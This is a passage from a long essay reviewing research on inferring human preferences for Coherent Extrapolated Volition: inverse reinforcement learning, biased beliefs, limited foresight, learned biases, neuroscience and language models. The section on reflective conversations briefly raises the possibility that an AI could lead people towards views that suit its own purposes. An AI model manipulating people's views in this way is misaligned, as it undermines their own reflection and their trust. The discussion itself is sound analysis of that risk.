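A doctor who knows which patients have an infection treats those patients and nobody else, however she weighs a missed infection against a needless treatment. Her decisions reveal that trade-off only when she is unsure who is infected. If she treats everyone whose chance of infection is above 20% and nobody else, a missed infection must be four times as bad to her as a needless treatment, because 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 × 1. The paper proves that such preferences are easier to identify when decisions are more uncertain, and that uncertain decisions can reveal a person's exact preferences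 even if she does not decide optimally.

In the doctor's case, the AI also has to know what she believes the chances are. Suppose she believes a patient has a 40% chance of infection when the real chance is 20%. A missed infection is then only one and a half times as bad to her as a needless treatment, since 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6 × 1. An AI that assumes her beliefs are accurate will instead infer that it is four times as bad. Showing her the true infection rates would separate the two explanations. If she then treats only patients above 40%, her belief was wrong, and if she still treats at 20%, she does consider a missed infection four times as bad.

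Economists call the usual assumption that people's beliefs are correct *rational expectations*. Rawat and Rust point out that IRL methods depend on it even when they learn directly from recorded events and never estimate anyone's beliefs. In the earlier example with ten situations and three actions in each, a person's policy was already not enough to determine her rewards. Dropping the assumption adds 270 unknowns about where she believes each action leads, because each of the 30 combinations of situation and action has nine independent probabilities.

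Economists have had more success when they already know what people want. Rawat and Rust describe research by Axel Anderson and colleagues (2025) on how professional tennis players choose where to aim each serve. Anderson and colleagues reasonably assumed that a server wants to win the game, so they scored a win as 1 and a loss as 0. They also restricted the mathematical form of the servers' beliefs. These assumptions let them infer how servers believed each direction affected their chances of winning, and they attributed the servers' poorer choices to distorted beliefs.

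These were real professionals making choices that mattered to them, so this is better evidence about false beliefs than any simulation. But most human wants are harder to write down than wanting to win a game of tennis. Rawat and Rust also note that few studies have examined whether people make worse choices than they could because they cannot work out what is best or because they believe something false.

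### Options and details that people overlook

If the woman at the doughnut store has never noticed the café, an AI that includes the café among her options will count her 200 doughnut lunches as 200 rejections of it. Evans and colleagues' program represents an overlooked option as a belief about whether it is available. For example, a walker who goes to the further doughnut store may have thought there was less than a 15% chance that the nearer one was open.

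Limited attention is harder to detect, because a person can know all her options and still leave something important out of her plan. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) builds on a psychological theory by Mark Ho and colleagues to model drivers who plan with a simplified picture of the road. A driver overtaking one car while another is in the passing lane needs both cars in her picture, but can leave out a third parked at the roadside.

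The model scores each possible picture by how well the resulting plan would work on the real road, minus one point for every object in the picture. It then adds a bias for each type of object, positive if the driver tends to notice it and negative if she tends to ignore it. At the start of the trip, she picks a picture by the noisy-choice rule, keeps it throughout, and does what would be best if the picture were complete.

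Banerjee and colleagues tested this on a simulated grid. Reaching the goal earns 100 points, hitting a traffic cone loses 10 and hitting a parked car loses 100. Driving on ice doesn't itself change the score, but a car on ice slips sideways 40% of the time. In their main example, the best driver avoids both patches of ice. A driver with a moderate bias towards ignoring ice crosses the first patch but not the second. One with a strong bias crosses both and risks hitting the parked cars.

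A standard IRL program might infer that these drivers like ice. Banerjee and colleagues gave such a program 100 trips by a driver with the moderate bias, along with the true rewards. It could also add bonuses for driving on ice and adjust the noise and the discount factor. Its best fit was a driver who steered more erratically than the original and sometimes missed the goal. The original driver had used two patches between the cones about equally, but the fitted driver mostly used the first.

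So assuming that the driver liked ice did not reproduce the behaviour caused by inattention to it. The program got this result because it could try only a few rewards. If it could have chosen any reward, it could have used the log-probability reward to match how often the driver took each action.

The researchers could also recover the biases from behaviour. They simulated 1,000 drivers with different biases and observed 125 trips by each. The estimates were good for ice and cones but worse for parked cars, because overlooking a parked car has such bad consequences that drivers tend to notice it whatever their bias. They then used ten traffic scenes recorded by the self-driving company Waymo. They simulated 215 drivers, each making 80 trips that totalled about 12 minutes, and recovered three biases about the movement of other vehicles.

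Real people had driven the surrounding cars in those scenes, but a trained program drove the car whose biases the researchers inferred. The researchers also supplied the true rewards in every experiment, so they inferred only what a driver overlooks, not what she wants. Rawat and Rust describe an approach by William Hoiles and colleagues (2020) that tries to infer both. It assumes that attention takes effort, and looks for a reward function and a measure of that effort that together explain a person's choices. Hoiles and colleagues applied it to YouTube comments.

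### How far ahead people look

A person with limited foresight and an impatient person may both ignore a later consequence. If someone spells out the steps that lead to it, the person with limited foresight may change her plan, but the impatient person may carry on because she already knew about it.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) uses the behaviour of real people to infer how far ahead they look. It cites earlier experiments in which time pressure made people plan less deeply and the prospect of a large loss made them stop thinking about a line of action. A model with one fixed planning depth would miss these changes.

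Their data came from two computer games. In one, 52 people tried to cross a road within 30 seconds, with points for progress and penalties for collisions. In the other, 47 people overtook cars on a three-lane highway, scoring more the faster they drove. The program learned one reward function together with several planners. Each planner adds up the reward over a fixed number of steps and uses a learned estimate of the reward after that. The planners for the crossing game planned 2, 3, 5 or 10 steps ahead, and those for the highway game planned between 2.4 and 4.8 seconds ahead. The program then learned how much weight to give each planner in each situation.

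Kim and colleagues tested the program on road layouts and traffic that were new to it. They measured how often the person took the action that the program rated most likely.

| Method | Crossing the road | Highway |
|---|---|---|
| Standard IRL, with no limit on foresight | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| One fixed depth | 61.0% | 65.4% |
| Depth that varies between episodes only | 61.7% | 67.5% |
| Depth that varies with the situation | 64.7% | 71.8% |
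| Plain imitation, with no reward function | 68.9% | 79.4% |
| Simple rule based on the time to a collision | 48.5% | 79.4% |

Varying the depth with the situation gave the best predictions of any method that infers a reward function. For pedestrians, most of the improvement over standard IRL came with the first fixed limit, while for drivers most of it came from letting the limit vary. Plain imitation was still more accurate, and on the highway a simple rule did equally well. But imitation does not separate people's wants from their mistakes, so these results aren't a serious objection if the aim is to learn what people want.

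More importantly, the new method predicted behaviour better than standard IRL but inferred fairly similar rewards. The two methods' rewards had a correlation of about 0.75 for pedestrians and 0.86 for drivers. Repeated runs of the same method agreed only slightly better for pedestrians (0.80 to 0.85) and about equally well for drivers (0.83 to 0.88). Limited foresight may therefore have mattered less for inferring what these people wanted than for predicting their next move. Kim and colleagues had no independent measure of what each participant wanted, so they could not check which rewards were more accurate.

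Kim and colleagues compared ten kinds of traffic situation. In all ten, the inferred reward was higher for stepping forward than for standing still, but in six of them participants stood still more often. If these inferred rewards are right, people waited because of what they expected to happen next, not because they liked waiting.

It is less clear that the inferred depth measures foresight. Drivers who rated themselves as more impulsive had larger shifts in depth when another vehicle was close, with a correlation of 0.42 after allowing for their scores in the game. But estimates of those shifts agreed poorly between training runs. The corresponding correlation for pedestrians could have been due to chance, and so could a link between depth and anxiety after allowing for game scores. Kim and colleagues propose testing this more directly by putting the same person under time pressure and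 seeing whether the inferred depth falls.

Limited foresight is also related to habit. A person who plans only a few steps ahead may judge the remaining steps by values she has learned from past outcomes. Mehdi Keramati and colleagues found in 2016 that a mixture of planning depths explained people's choices in a three-stage task better than any single depth did, and they described habit as one end of this range. Kim and colleagues use the same idea for the steps beyond each planner's limit, but they do not measure habit separately. To measure it, an AI would need to see what people do just after a familiar choice stops being rewarding. The woman whose doughnuts have gone stale might keep buying them for a week out of habit, but if she still buys them a year later, she probably likes them stale.

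### People who are still finding out what they like

The explanations so far assume that a person's way of choosing stays fixed while the AI watches. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption. Its example is someone who tries many kinds of film before deciding that she likes thrillers most. An AI that sees only which films she picks has to work out her preferences while she is still discovering them.

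How much the AI can learn depends on how she learns. One kind of learner in the paper is *no-regret*, meaning that her average reward approaches that of the best option. The AI can easily find her best option by assuming that it is whatever she chose last. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the AI's total loss from this strategy is at most one unit more than hers. But it may never learn anything else. Suppose she watches a thriller every evening. She counts as a no-regret learner whether she likes only thrillers or likes every kind of film equally, so the AI can't tell which is true, however long it observes her.

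The other kind of learner follows the noisy-choice rule, using estimates of her own rewards that gradually become accurate. She still occasionally chooses options she likes less, so the AI can learn how much she likes them. Suppose she picks evenly among comedies, westerns and thrillers for 30 evenings, then settles into choosing thrillers 80% of the time and each of the others 10%. With b = 1, the settled pattern means that she values a thriller about 2.1 units more than either of the others. After 100 evenings, she will have chosen an average of 66 thrillers and 17 of each other kind, and an AI that counts all her choices equally would estimate a gap of 1.4. After 1,000 evenings the estimate would be about 2.0, because the first 30 evenings would be only a small share of the data.

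Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that this kind of counting works in general if her estimates improve fast enough. For example, if her accumulated error grows as the square root of the number of choices, the AI's accumulated error grows only slightly faster, so its average error per choice falls towards zero. The guarantee is weaker if she rarely picks some options, because the AI then has little evidence about them.

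These are theorems, and the paper does not test them on people. They also assume that she eventually learns what she likes. Someone who sees one bad western and never tries another may behave for the rest of her life exactly like someone who dislikes westerns. The difference matters for CEV because the first person might want to watch westerns if she "knew more".

### The cost of a richer model

Allowing for more explanations makes an AI less likely to use a false model, but it also lets more utility functions fit the same behaviour. Suppose someone's attraction to the noodle shop is the utility she gets from noodles multiplied by how likely she thinks the shop is to be open, and her behaviour shows that this product is 4.5. She may be 90% sure that it is open and value noodles at 5, or 50% sure and value them at 9. An AI that assumes she knows the shop is open would conclude that she values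 noodles at 4.5. An AI that allows for uncertainty in her belief could not choose between these possibilities, even after watching her set out in the same state of mind on a hundred more days. Watching her on one day when she has just phoned the shop and heard that it is open would help more, because the AI would then know her belief.

An AI needs a different kind of variation to estimate each new unknown. To estimate how someone discounts, it needs choices with different delays, and to estimate her attention, it needs occasions when an important detail was easy to notice and others when it was not. Sometimes the variation can come from observing different people. Rawat and Rust cite a proof by Yao and colleagues (2024) that observing people who plan over different horizons can be enough to determine both their rewards and their discount factors, assuming they all share one reward function.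 The explanations can also combine, since an impatient person can have false beliefs and bad habits too. If each of the eight explanations can be present or absent, the AI has 256 kinds of planner to consider, even before it estimates any parameters.

When the evidence is not varied enough to explain behaviour on its own, researchers have to add assumptions, as the studies of real people did. Anderson and colleagues could infer the beliefs of tennis players because they assumed that the players wanted to win. Kim and colleagues could infer rewards and foresight together because they assumed that the reward function was the same at every planning depth. These assumptions are reasonable for tennis and a driving game, but in the rest of life people often want several things at once and disagree about which of their own choices were mistakes, so an AI would have a harder time finding safe assumptions.

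## What could single out the right explanation

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that an AI cannot separate people's wants from their mistakes by observation alone. It also needs at least one *normative assumption*, which is an assumption about what counts as a want and what counts as a mistake. Examples are "people are fairly good at getting what they want" and "regret usually marks a mistake". Armstrong and Mindermann hoped that a few weak normative assumptions would be enough for an AI to infer the rest from data. Researchers have looked for such assumptions in tasks with known goals, in people's judgements of their own errors, in the brain and in language.

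### Learning people's biases from data

Programs like the one that interpreted Alice's walk to the doughnut store can only find biases that a researcher has programmed them to look for. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tested whether a program could learn a person's planner instead. In its opening example, a graduate student starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and finishes late. An AI using the noisy-choice rule cannot tell whether she underestimated the work and wanted to finish earlier, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later.

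Their program used a neural network that takes a map and a set of rewards and produces a policy. Given the rewards, the program can adjust the network until its output matches what the person does, and the network then models her planner. Given a model of the planner, it can keep the network fixed and adjust the rewards until the output matches.

Shah and colleagues first assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar environments. This still allows a model in which the person's wants and planner are both reversed, so they tried two further assumptions. In one version, they assumed that the rewards for some tasks were known. The program learned the planner from those tasks and used it to infer the remaining rewards. In the other, they gave the program no rewards but assumed that people plan almost perfectly. They trained a network to imitate a simulated perfect planner, then adjusted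 the network and the rewards together to fit the person's behaviour.

They tested both versions on simulated people who moved around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried a reward or a penalty. One kind of person planned perfectly. The other kinds gave in to temptation like Alice, took detours to avoid it like Beth, looked only a few steps ahead, or overestimated or underestimated their chance of moving successfully. Each kind was simulated with and without noise in its choices. The program saw 8,000 policies, and in the first version it knew the rewards behind 7,000 of them. Shah and colleagues then planned a route using the inferred rewards and measured how much of the best possible score it earned.

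Averaged across the simulated people, the program earned 89.5% when it was given some of the rewards and 86.4% when it assumed nearly perfect planning. The same kind of network earned 79.7% when it assumed the noisy-choice rule and 67.0% when it assumed perfect choice. The program earned only 2.6% when it had to learn the planner and the rewards together without starting from a perfect planner. The version without known rewards therefore owed most of its success to the assumption that people plan well.

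Neural networks are also imprecise planners. When the simulated person planned perfectly, a program that computed plans exactly earned 98.1%, and the two learned planners earned about 87%. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss was much larger than the benefit of learning people's biases, but their detailed results are more favourable to learning. The exact program averaged only 71.9% over all the simulated people, although it earned over 96% for the two kinds affected by temptation when their choices had no noise. It must have done much worse with some of the others, and an AI would not know in advance which kind of person it was watching.

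The score is also lenient, because a program can do well by finding the best square and staying there, even if it has inferred little about the person's other wants. Shah and colleagues suspect this is why assuming that people choose perfectly worked for some of the biased people. CEV requires knowing how people trade one want off against another, which this score hardly measures.

Shah and colleagues did not test the method on real people, and they considered their first assumption very strong, because people probably have different biases in different tasks. A student who underestimates how long a paper will take may still judge accurately how long a potato takes to cook. An AI could most safely assume the rewards in games such as tennis, but a model of planning learned from tennis may not accurately describe how people choose careers. The assumption that people plan almost perfectly is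 reasonable for things they practise every day, but much less so for the choices that CEV is meant to improve.

Theories of limited thinking might supply the planner without any such tasks. Under these theories, many biases are the best use of scarce mental effort in the environments where humans evolved. Armstrong and Mindermann thought that explaining much apparent irrationality this way was possible in principle but extremely difficult in practice. The approach also assumes, falsely, that people want roughly what evolution selected for, which would make using contraception a mistake.

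### Using people's judgements of their own errors

The drinker's morning regrets cannot by themselves show which of his actions are mistakes, but an AI could follow a rule that gives them weight. Armstrong later drew up a research agenda along these lines, which he discussed in the Future of Life Institute interview *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019). Under this agenda, the designers supply the assumptions and definitions, and the AI does most of the inferring.

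The agenda starts from what Armstrong calls *partial preferences*, which are comparisons a person makes in her head between two situations that differ in one respect, such as being rich or being poor. Armstrong acknowledged that counting these comparisons as preferences is a choice that the facts do not require. This choice avoids the theorem, which covers only behaviour, because the comparisons happen inside the mind.

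The AI would learn how a person compares things by working out how she would answer short hypothetical questions. Long questioning can create new preferences, so the questions should leave her in a normal state of mind. The AI would then estimate how strong each preference is, extend her preferences to situations she has never considered, and add them together, giving stronger ones more weight.

Some of her preferences are about her other preferences, so her own judgement of her errors affects the result. A wish to be more generous adds weight to her generous impulses, and a wish to be free of some bias reduces the weight of the impulses she blames on it. The drinker's morning regrets would reduce the weight of his evening craving, though a strong enough craving could still outweigh them. The agenda also accounts for false beliefs. If a man wants to date someone only because he thinks it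 would make him happy and respected, the AI would record that he wants happiness and respect, and would steer him away from the relationship if it would bring neither.

*Full toy model for preference learning* applies the procedure to a simple invented agent with contradictory and incomplete preferences. Working through the example suggested a cleaner way to combine those preferences. Nobody could yet carry out the full procedure on a human, and Armstrong gave it a little over a 10% chance of leading to a safe AI. He was 95% confident that some of the ideas would help other approaches.

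The procedure relies on people's judgements of what is rational, and these vary. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study in which Joan Miller found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In 1974 Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found that people disagreed about which choices between gambles were rational, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other answer. The order of the questions can also change how people describe their values. Short, neutral questions might reduce the questioner's influence, but they would not remove the influence of the culture someone grew up in.

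People also find it easier to recognise a bias than to say how large it is. In experiments by Dan Ariely and colleagues, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. Most people would call this a mistake. To correct for it, an AI would have to know how many dollars the digits added to each offer, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

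One reader of the agenda doubted that an AI could extend partial preferences to unfamiliar cases. He valued positive conscious experiences, but had no idea how to tell whether an arbitrary physical system was having one. Armstrong agreed that machine learning could not do this. He saw this as part of the problem of working out what the concepts in a person's head refer to, a problem that also faces anyone trying to infer what a person wants from their brain.

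### A utility function hidden in the brain

Muehlhauser's suggestion that one of the brain's valuation systems might hold a consistent utility function came from a 2011 chapter by the neuroscientist Peter Dayan. It describes three systems that each put a value on a person's options:

- The *model-based* system predicts what an action will lead to and judges how good that would be.
- The *model-free* system remembers how well an action turned out before, but not what the result was.
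- The *Pavlovian* system has built-in responses, such as approaching food and withdrawing from danger.

Suppose an animal has learned to press a lever for cheese, and the cheese is now poisoned. The model-based system can compute that the lever is no longer worth pressing, but the model-free system still assigns value to pressing it. The Pavlovian system can be even less flexible. In an experiment Wayne Hershberger published in 1986, food moved away when animals approached and came closer when they retreated, yet they could not help approaching.

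Muehlhauser thought that on reflection he might accept the model-based system's values and reject the other two systems as crude approximations. An AI could then start CEV from the model-based values and treat the influence of the other systems as error. He also warned that nobody knew how the three systems combine to produce a choice, or whether the model-based system uses anything like a consistent utility function.

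Yudkowsky distrusted the idea because it would make CEV so much easier. He worried that someone would adopt it and then discover that love and friendship were in the other two systems. Muehlhauser's post originally quoted him as welcoming the idea, but Muehlhauser corrected it when Yudkowsky objected.

This worry is reasonable because, as one reader pointed out, natural selection acted only on the combined output of the three systems. The model-based system might undervalue friendship because the other two have always made up the difference, and if so, its values would be wrong on their own. Another reader feared that people would not enjoy the world they now want, because much of their enjoyment may come from instinct and habit. Muehlhauser replied that people would, on reflection, want minds that take pleasure in getting what they want. But he was relying on reflection to decide which values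 count, and reflection probably depends mostly on the model-based system.

Later neuroscience makes it harder to draw a line between the systems. In 2011 Nathaniel Daw and colleagues scanned people's brains during a task that separates model-based from model-free choice. Signals in the ventral striatum, a region previously associated with model-free learning, reflected both kinds of valuation. In 2020 Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare found that people given clearer instructions for the same kind of task made mostly model-based choices. Some of the apparent evidence for a model-free system in people may therefore have come from participants who misunderstood the task. Keramati and colleagues' finding that people mix several planning depths, with habit at one end of the range, also fits a gradual difference better than separate systems. The distinction still helps describe how people compute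 values, but the brain does not seem to keep the three sets of values in separate places where an AI could save one and discard the others.

### Ku's MetaEthical.AI

June Ku's MetaEthical.AI proposal would use the whole brain instead of choosing one system within it. *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment* assumes that the AI has unlimited computing power and a complete physical model of the world, including every adult human brain. For each brain, the AI looks for a decision algorithm that matches the brain's causal processes step by step and explains the brain's behaviour most compactly. It then works out what the symbols in that algorithm refer to in the world. For the poker player Alice, it would try to find out whether the quantity that determines her call tracks the cards or Bob's manner.

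The first condition excludes some models that fit Alice's behaviour perfectly, such as a planner that looks up each action in a list regardless of what she wants, because her brain does not work like that. But it might not exclude a model with all its signs reversed, because the steps in her brain would be the same. A brain signal that rises before she picks something could measure how much she wants it, or how much she dislikes it if her brain always picks what she likes least. Defining a decision algorithm as something that aims for higher utility would exclude the reversed model, but that definition is a very mild normative assumption.

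Ku's method also has to separate Alice's values from her mistakes. It defines her *rational utility function* as the one her decision algorithm would arrive at if it made better decisions, by its own higher-level standards, about what to value and how to decide, without "unrelated distortions of value". One reader asked how the AI could recognise a distortion unless it already had a separate definition of her values. Another, after about an hour with the proposal, could not see where the models of the brain and the world would come from, and wondered how the method would treat people whose picture of the world does not match the real one.

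*New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley* calls the proposal's details "an initial prototype". No one has a complete physical model of a brain, but in *25 min talk on metaethical ai with questions from stuart*, Ku explains that a real system could make its best guess from other data about people. It would still need an accurate concept of what it was estimating. On this view, the proposal defines what an AI should look for, and the AI would have to infer it from what people do and say.

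### Inferring wants from other wants

People's actions show only a small part of what they care about. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, points out that he values not having a scorpion in his bedroom but has never had an opportunity to show it. An AI that learned only from his behaviour would miss this preference, however well it understood his mistakes. It would also miss preferences about new technologies and about disasters that have never happened. These gaps matter more as an AI becomes more capable, because it can bring about more outcomes that nobody has ever reacted to.

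Yet people fill these gaps easily. De Font-Reaulx is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he has never met, would not want a scorpion in his bedroom. He infers this from other things the cousin presumably wants, such as health. Similarly, if Miriam does not want flu and believes that a vaccine helps to prevent it, an AI can infer that she wants the vaccine. If it sees her get vaccinated, it can also infer that she wants to avoid flu.

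De Font-Reaulx proposes a formula for these inferences. The value of an outcome to a person is its value for its own sake plus the difference that she believes it makes to other things she values:

value of vaccination = value for its own sake + (expected value with it − expected value without it).

Suppose the injection itself is worth −2 to Miriam and flu is worth −50. She believes the vaccine cuts her risk of flu from 20% to 5%. That reduction is worth 0.15 × 50 = 7.5 to her, so the vaccine's total value is 5.5 and she gets vaccinated. If she falsely believed it raised her risk to 30%, its total value would be −2 − 0.10 × 50 = −7 and she would refuse. An AI that recorded only the −7 would conclude that she dislikes vaccination. An AI that separately recorded her belief about the risk and the values she places on flu and the injection could correct the belief, leave the values unchanged,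 and calculate that she would want the vaccine if she knew more.

This is the calculation that CEV needs, and de Font-Reaulx objects that a utility function hides it, because a single number for vaccination does not show why Miriam values it. He also says that IRL treats the vaccine as something she enjoys for its own sake. That is not always fair, since many IRL methods separate immediate rewards from long-run value. The main difficulty is that her behaviour may fit either account, as with the woman and her umbrella: she may value the vaccine for itself or as a means to something else. De Font-Reaulx's formula can represent both, but an AI needs information about Miriam's beliefs to choose between them.

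His paper argues, without an experiment, that people's wants are much more predictable than their variety suggests, because most of them serve more basic wants. If so, an AI that correctly identified people's basic wants could predict their attitudes to many things they have never encountered, but an error in a basic want would spread to everything inferred from it. Some wants may also be hard to model this way. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that preferences leave out much of the meaning of human values, and that utility functions don't allow for the possibility that some values cannot be measured on a common scale. For example, someone may turn down a better job out of loyalty to a friend and be unable to say how much extra pay the loyalty is worth.

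### Conversations that help people reflect

An AI can ask people for reasons that their actions do not show. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) tested a system that does this through conversation. In the first study, 21 people watched short scenes of a simulated agent picking apples among its neighbours' orchards, and said whether it was being respectful and why. The system used GPT-3.5, a now dated language model, to guess which features they were using and suggest others they might consider. After they responded, it asked about a scene it was unsure of. It then used each person's whole conversation to judge new scenes on their behalf.

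People meant different things by "respectful". One person cared only about whether the agent stayed in its own orchard, while three others each considered seven features. The system scored 68% at matching people's own later judgements, where guessing would score 50%. A version that collected explanations without discussing them scored 59%. In a second study, nine people decided whom a self-driving car should save in an unavoidable accident. The system scored 65%, and the version without discussion scored 53%.

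More examples sometimes worked better than conversation. Small neural networks trained on 30 of each person's judgements reached only 59% in the first study but 79% in the second. The conversations used four examples in the first study and six in the second.

The full system's higher scores may also be partly due to the conversation changing people's views, rather than to the system understanding people better. Several participants changed their idea of respect after the system suggested new features. Participants judged the test scenes after the conversation, and Blair and colleagues scored both versions against those judgements, but only the full system had a record of how people's views had changed.

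Blair and colleagues do not regard this change as a fault. They cite psychologists who think that people construct many of their preferences when asked about an unfamiliar subject, so the participants may have had no settled idea of respect beforehand. CEV also expects people's views to change as they think. But if the questions affect the answer, an AI could lead people towards views that suit its own purposes or are easier to satisfy. It would need some way to tell helping someone think from persuading them, and these studies, with 30 participants, could not settle how to do that.

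### Language models and shared judgements

Language models might supply some of the assumptions that behaviour doesn't provide. They learn to predict text, and people often write about temptation, regret, habit and bad luck. A language model's explanation of why a lonely man drinks every evening would probably mention his loneliness or his habit. It is very unlikely to be that he wants tense evenings and plans badly, because hardly anyone writes that about drinkers. The model may have learned enough of a human theory of mind to separate wants from mistakes without anyone writing out the rules.

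This is consistent with the theorem, because text is behaviour too, and the designers add a normative assumption when they decide to trust the judgements in it. But that assumption can now be short, for example that a mistake is whatever most people would call a mistake if they knew the circumstances. The training data would supply the many particular judgements that Armstrong expected someone to have to write by hand.

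There is some evidence that language models pick up people's assumptions about one another, including false ones. In 2024 Ryan Liu and colleagues asked several leading models of the time to predict how people would choose between gambles, and the models predicted more rational choices than people make. People also tend to assume that others act rationally. When the models inferred what someone wanted from that person's choices, their inferences correlated strongly with those of human participants. The models had therefore learned how people interpret each other better than how people choose.

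Later models may well predict choices more accurately, but accurate predictions would not show whose interpretation an AI should trust. If Americans and Indians explain the same act differently, a model may learn both explanations and give whichever is more common in its training data or better fits the wording of the question. People also write to impress and persuade, so their published judgements may differ from what they privately think.

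Predicting people's judgements also differs from improving on them. A language model learns to predict what people would write about situations like those in its training data. CEV requires it to work out what they would say about situations nobody has written about, and if they were better informed than anyone who wrote the text. A model trained only on text from the 1930s, when few people knew that smoking causes lung cancer, would probably describe smoking as a harmless pleasure, because most people at the time would have said the same. An AI pursuing CEV would have to discover that smoking is harmful, and then work out what a smoker would want if he knew this.

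## Extrapolating from an inferred model of a person

Once an AI has a model of a person, extrapolation means changing parts of that model and running it again. Yudkowsky described the basic idea in a comment on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, an article by Muehlhauser and a co-author. Someone is about to drink a glass of bleach, thinking it is water, and an accurate model of him predicts that he will drink it. If the AI has recorded his beliefs separately from his wants, as with Miriam and the vaccine, it can correct the mistaken belief and run the model again, which now predicts that he will ask for water.

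CEV's definition implies four steps:

1. Correct the person's beliefs.
2. Improve the person's reasoning, for example by allowing more time or removing known errors.
3. Apply the person's wishes about their own character, weakening the wants they would like to lose and strengthening the ones they would like to have.
4. Go back to step 1, because someone with different wants may notice different facts and wish for different changes.

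The AI has to work out what the improved version of a person would want for the person as they are, rather than do what the improved version would do. A woman who wants to see a film and doesn't know when it starts should look up the time, but a version of her who knew everything would have no reason to.

### How inference errors carry through

Every Sunday a woman chooses between calling her sister for an hour and painting for an hour. Painting is worth 3 to her. In one model, she values the call at 4, while in another she values it at 1 and habit adds a pull of 3. Under the noisy-choice rule with b = 1, both models predict that she will call her sister on 73% of Sundays.

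The models give different results only when the AI extrapolates. Clearer thought removes the pull of a habit but not a want, so the woman in the second model gives up the calls and paints. If she really values the call at 4, an AI that recorded it as a habit will remove something she wants, and acting on its result will leave her 1 unit worse off each Sunday. If the calls really are a habit, an AI that recorded them as a want will keep them through every round of extrapolation, leaving her 2 units worse off each Sunday.

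Asking the extrapolated woman is a poor way to find out whether the AI has removed a real want, because she no longer misses the calls. Errors about her reasoning can also grow during extrapolation. If part of her planner produces excuses for what she has already decided to do, and the AI mistakes this for ordinary reasoning, giving her more time to think will only improve the excuses.

### Fred's hatred of Steve

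Yudkowsky worked through a harder case in 2004. Fred decides to murder Steve, and says that Steve hurts people and has to be stopped. The AI looks into Fred's mind and finds that he hates Steve and that his stated reason is a rationalisation. But Fred also believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill, and he hopes to become one of the celestial beings of pure energy in his people's myths, who hate nobody. The AI predicts that his wish to be free of hatred will survive when he learns that these beings are mythical, and will grow stronger over the years. When it models a Fred with less hatred, he no longer wants to kill Steve and is horrified that he ever wanted to.

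Yudkowsky concluded that Fred's volition does not include killing Steve. He called this a medium-distance volition, one that today's Fred would accept only after long argument.

The result depends on how the AI classifies Fred's hatred. Suppose killing Steve scores 8 for satisfying the hatred and −5 for breaking Fred's principle, a total of 3, so he decides to do it. If the AI treats the hatred as something Fred would be better without, it removes the 8, and killing Steve scores −5. But the AI might instead treat the hatred as what Fred really wants and the principle as a slogan he learned from his elders, in which case it removes the −5, and killing Steve scores 8. The extrapolated Fred would then want to kill Steve more than the real Fred does, and would be more capable of doing it because he knows more and thinks faster.

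In a third model, Fred means what he says. He wants to protect people and believes that Steve is dangerous. If Steve is harmless, a better-informed Fred would drop the plan, but if Steve does hurt people, Fred might not. An AI that couldn't see into Fred's mind could test this model by showing him good evidence that Steve is harmless. If Fred then looked for another reason to kill Steve, hatred would be the more likely explanation.

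Fred's horror at his earlier self is weaker evidence than it seems, because a Fred without the principle might be equally embarrassed that he had ever hesitated. His present wishes are better evidence, since he hopes to lose his hatred but not his principle. To use them, the AI has to make the normative assumption that people's wishes about their own wants take priority. Under Armstrong's research agenda, such wishes only add weight to a want or remove weight from it, so a strong enough hatred could survive.

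The assumption can also do harm. Suppose a left-handed boy's teachers have told him that only wicked people use their left hand, and he sincerely wishes he could stop. His case resembles Fred's, except that his wish would probably disappear once he learned that his teachers were wrong. If an AI corrects his beliefs before applying his wishes about himself, the extrapolated boy will still be left-handed. If it applies those wishes first, the extrapolated boy will be right-handed, and will learn only afterwards that using his left hand was never wrong.

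### The order of information and experience

The order in which someone learns things can matter within a single step too. It makes no difference to someone who reasons perfectly about evidence. If one fact multiplies the odds of a claim by 4 and another halves them, the odds double whichever fact comes first. People don't reason perfectly, and a commenter called Marcello objected in 2008 that someone's mood on hearing an argument could influence which arguments they came to trust. Loeb (1995) raised a similar problem for philosophical theories that define a person's good by their informed desires. The way someone presents information can change what people want, and a desire that changes for this reason has not obviously improved.

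Better reasoning might make people's beliefs less dependent on order, but there is no similar rule for combining the effects of experiences on their wants. A girl might come to love the sea if she grows up in a fishing village, or the stage if she grows up in a theatre. Wei Dai, a frequent critic of CEV, argued that someone with different life experiences becomes a different person with different values. If so, an AI could not learn a complete and consistent utility function by placing a model of someone in many virtual environments, giving it false memories of how it got there, and watching what it does. Rohin Shah replied that anyone who accepts this premise has a very good reason to think that no AI designed to maximise expected utility would work.

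The third step of extrapolation can make the paths diverge further. Yudkowsky pointed out that uncertainty about what kind of person you want to be may affect hundreds or millions of your other decisions. He thought this step could also make the paths converge. For example, someone who can't decide between living in Detroit and Salt Lake City might predictably move to Australia if she were a nicer person.

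This matters more for CEV if the different versions of a person disagree about whether to kill Steve than if they disagree only about where to live. Nobody can send the same person down two fifty-year paths to see how they would disagree, so an AI would have to rely on its models.

### Whether there is a single better-informed self

Philosophers had already asked whether anyone has a single better-informed self. In 1986 Peter Railton identified a person's good with "what he would want himself to want" if he were fully and vividly informed and made no errors of reasoning. This definition handles the case of the woman who doesn't know when her film starts, because it depends on what her informed self would want for her. Rosati (1995) called such theories "Ideal Advisor" accounts.

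Sobel (1994) argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that the approach is unworkable. Muehlhauser and his co-author examined whether four of Sobel's objections also apply to CEV.

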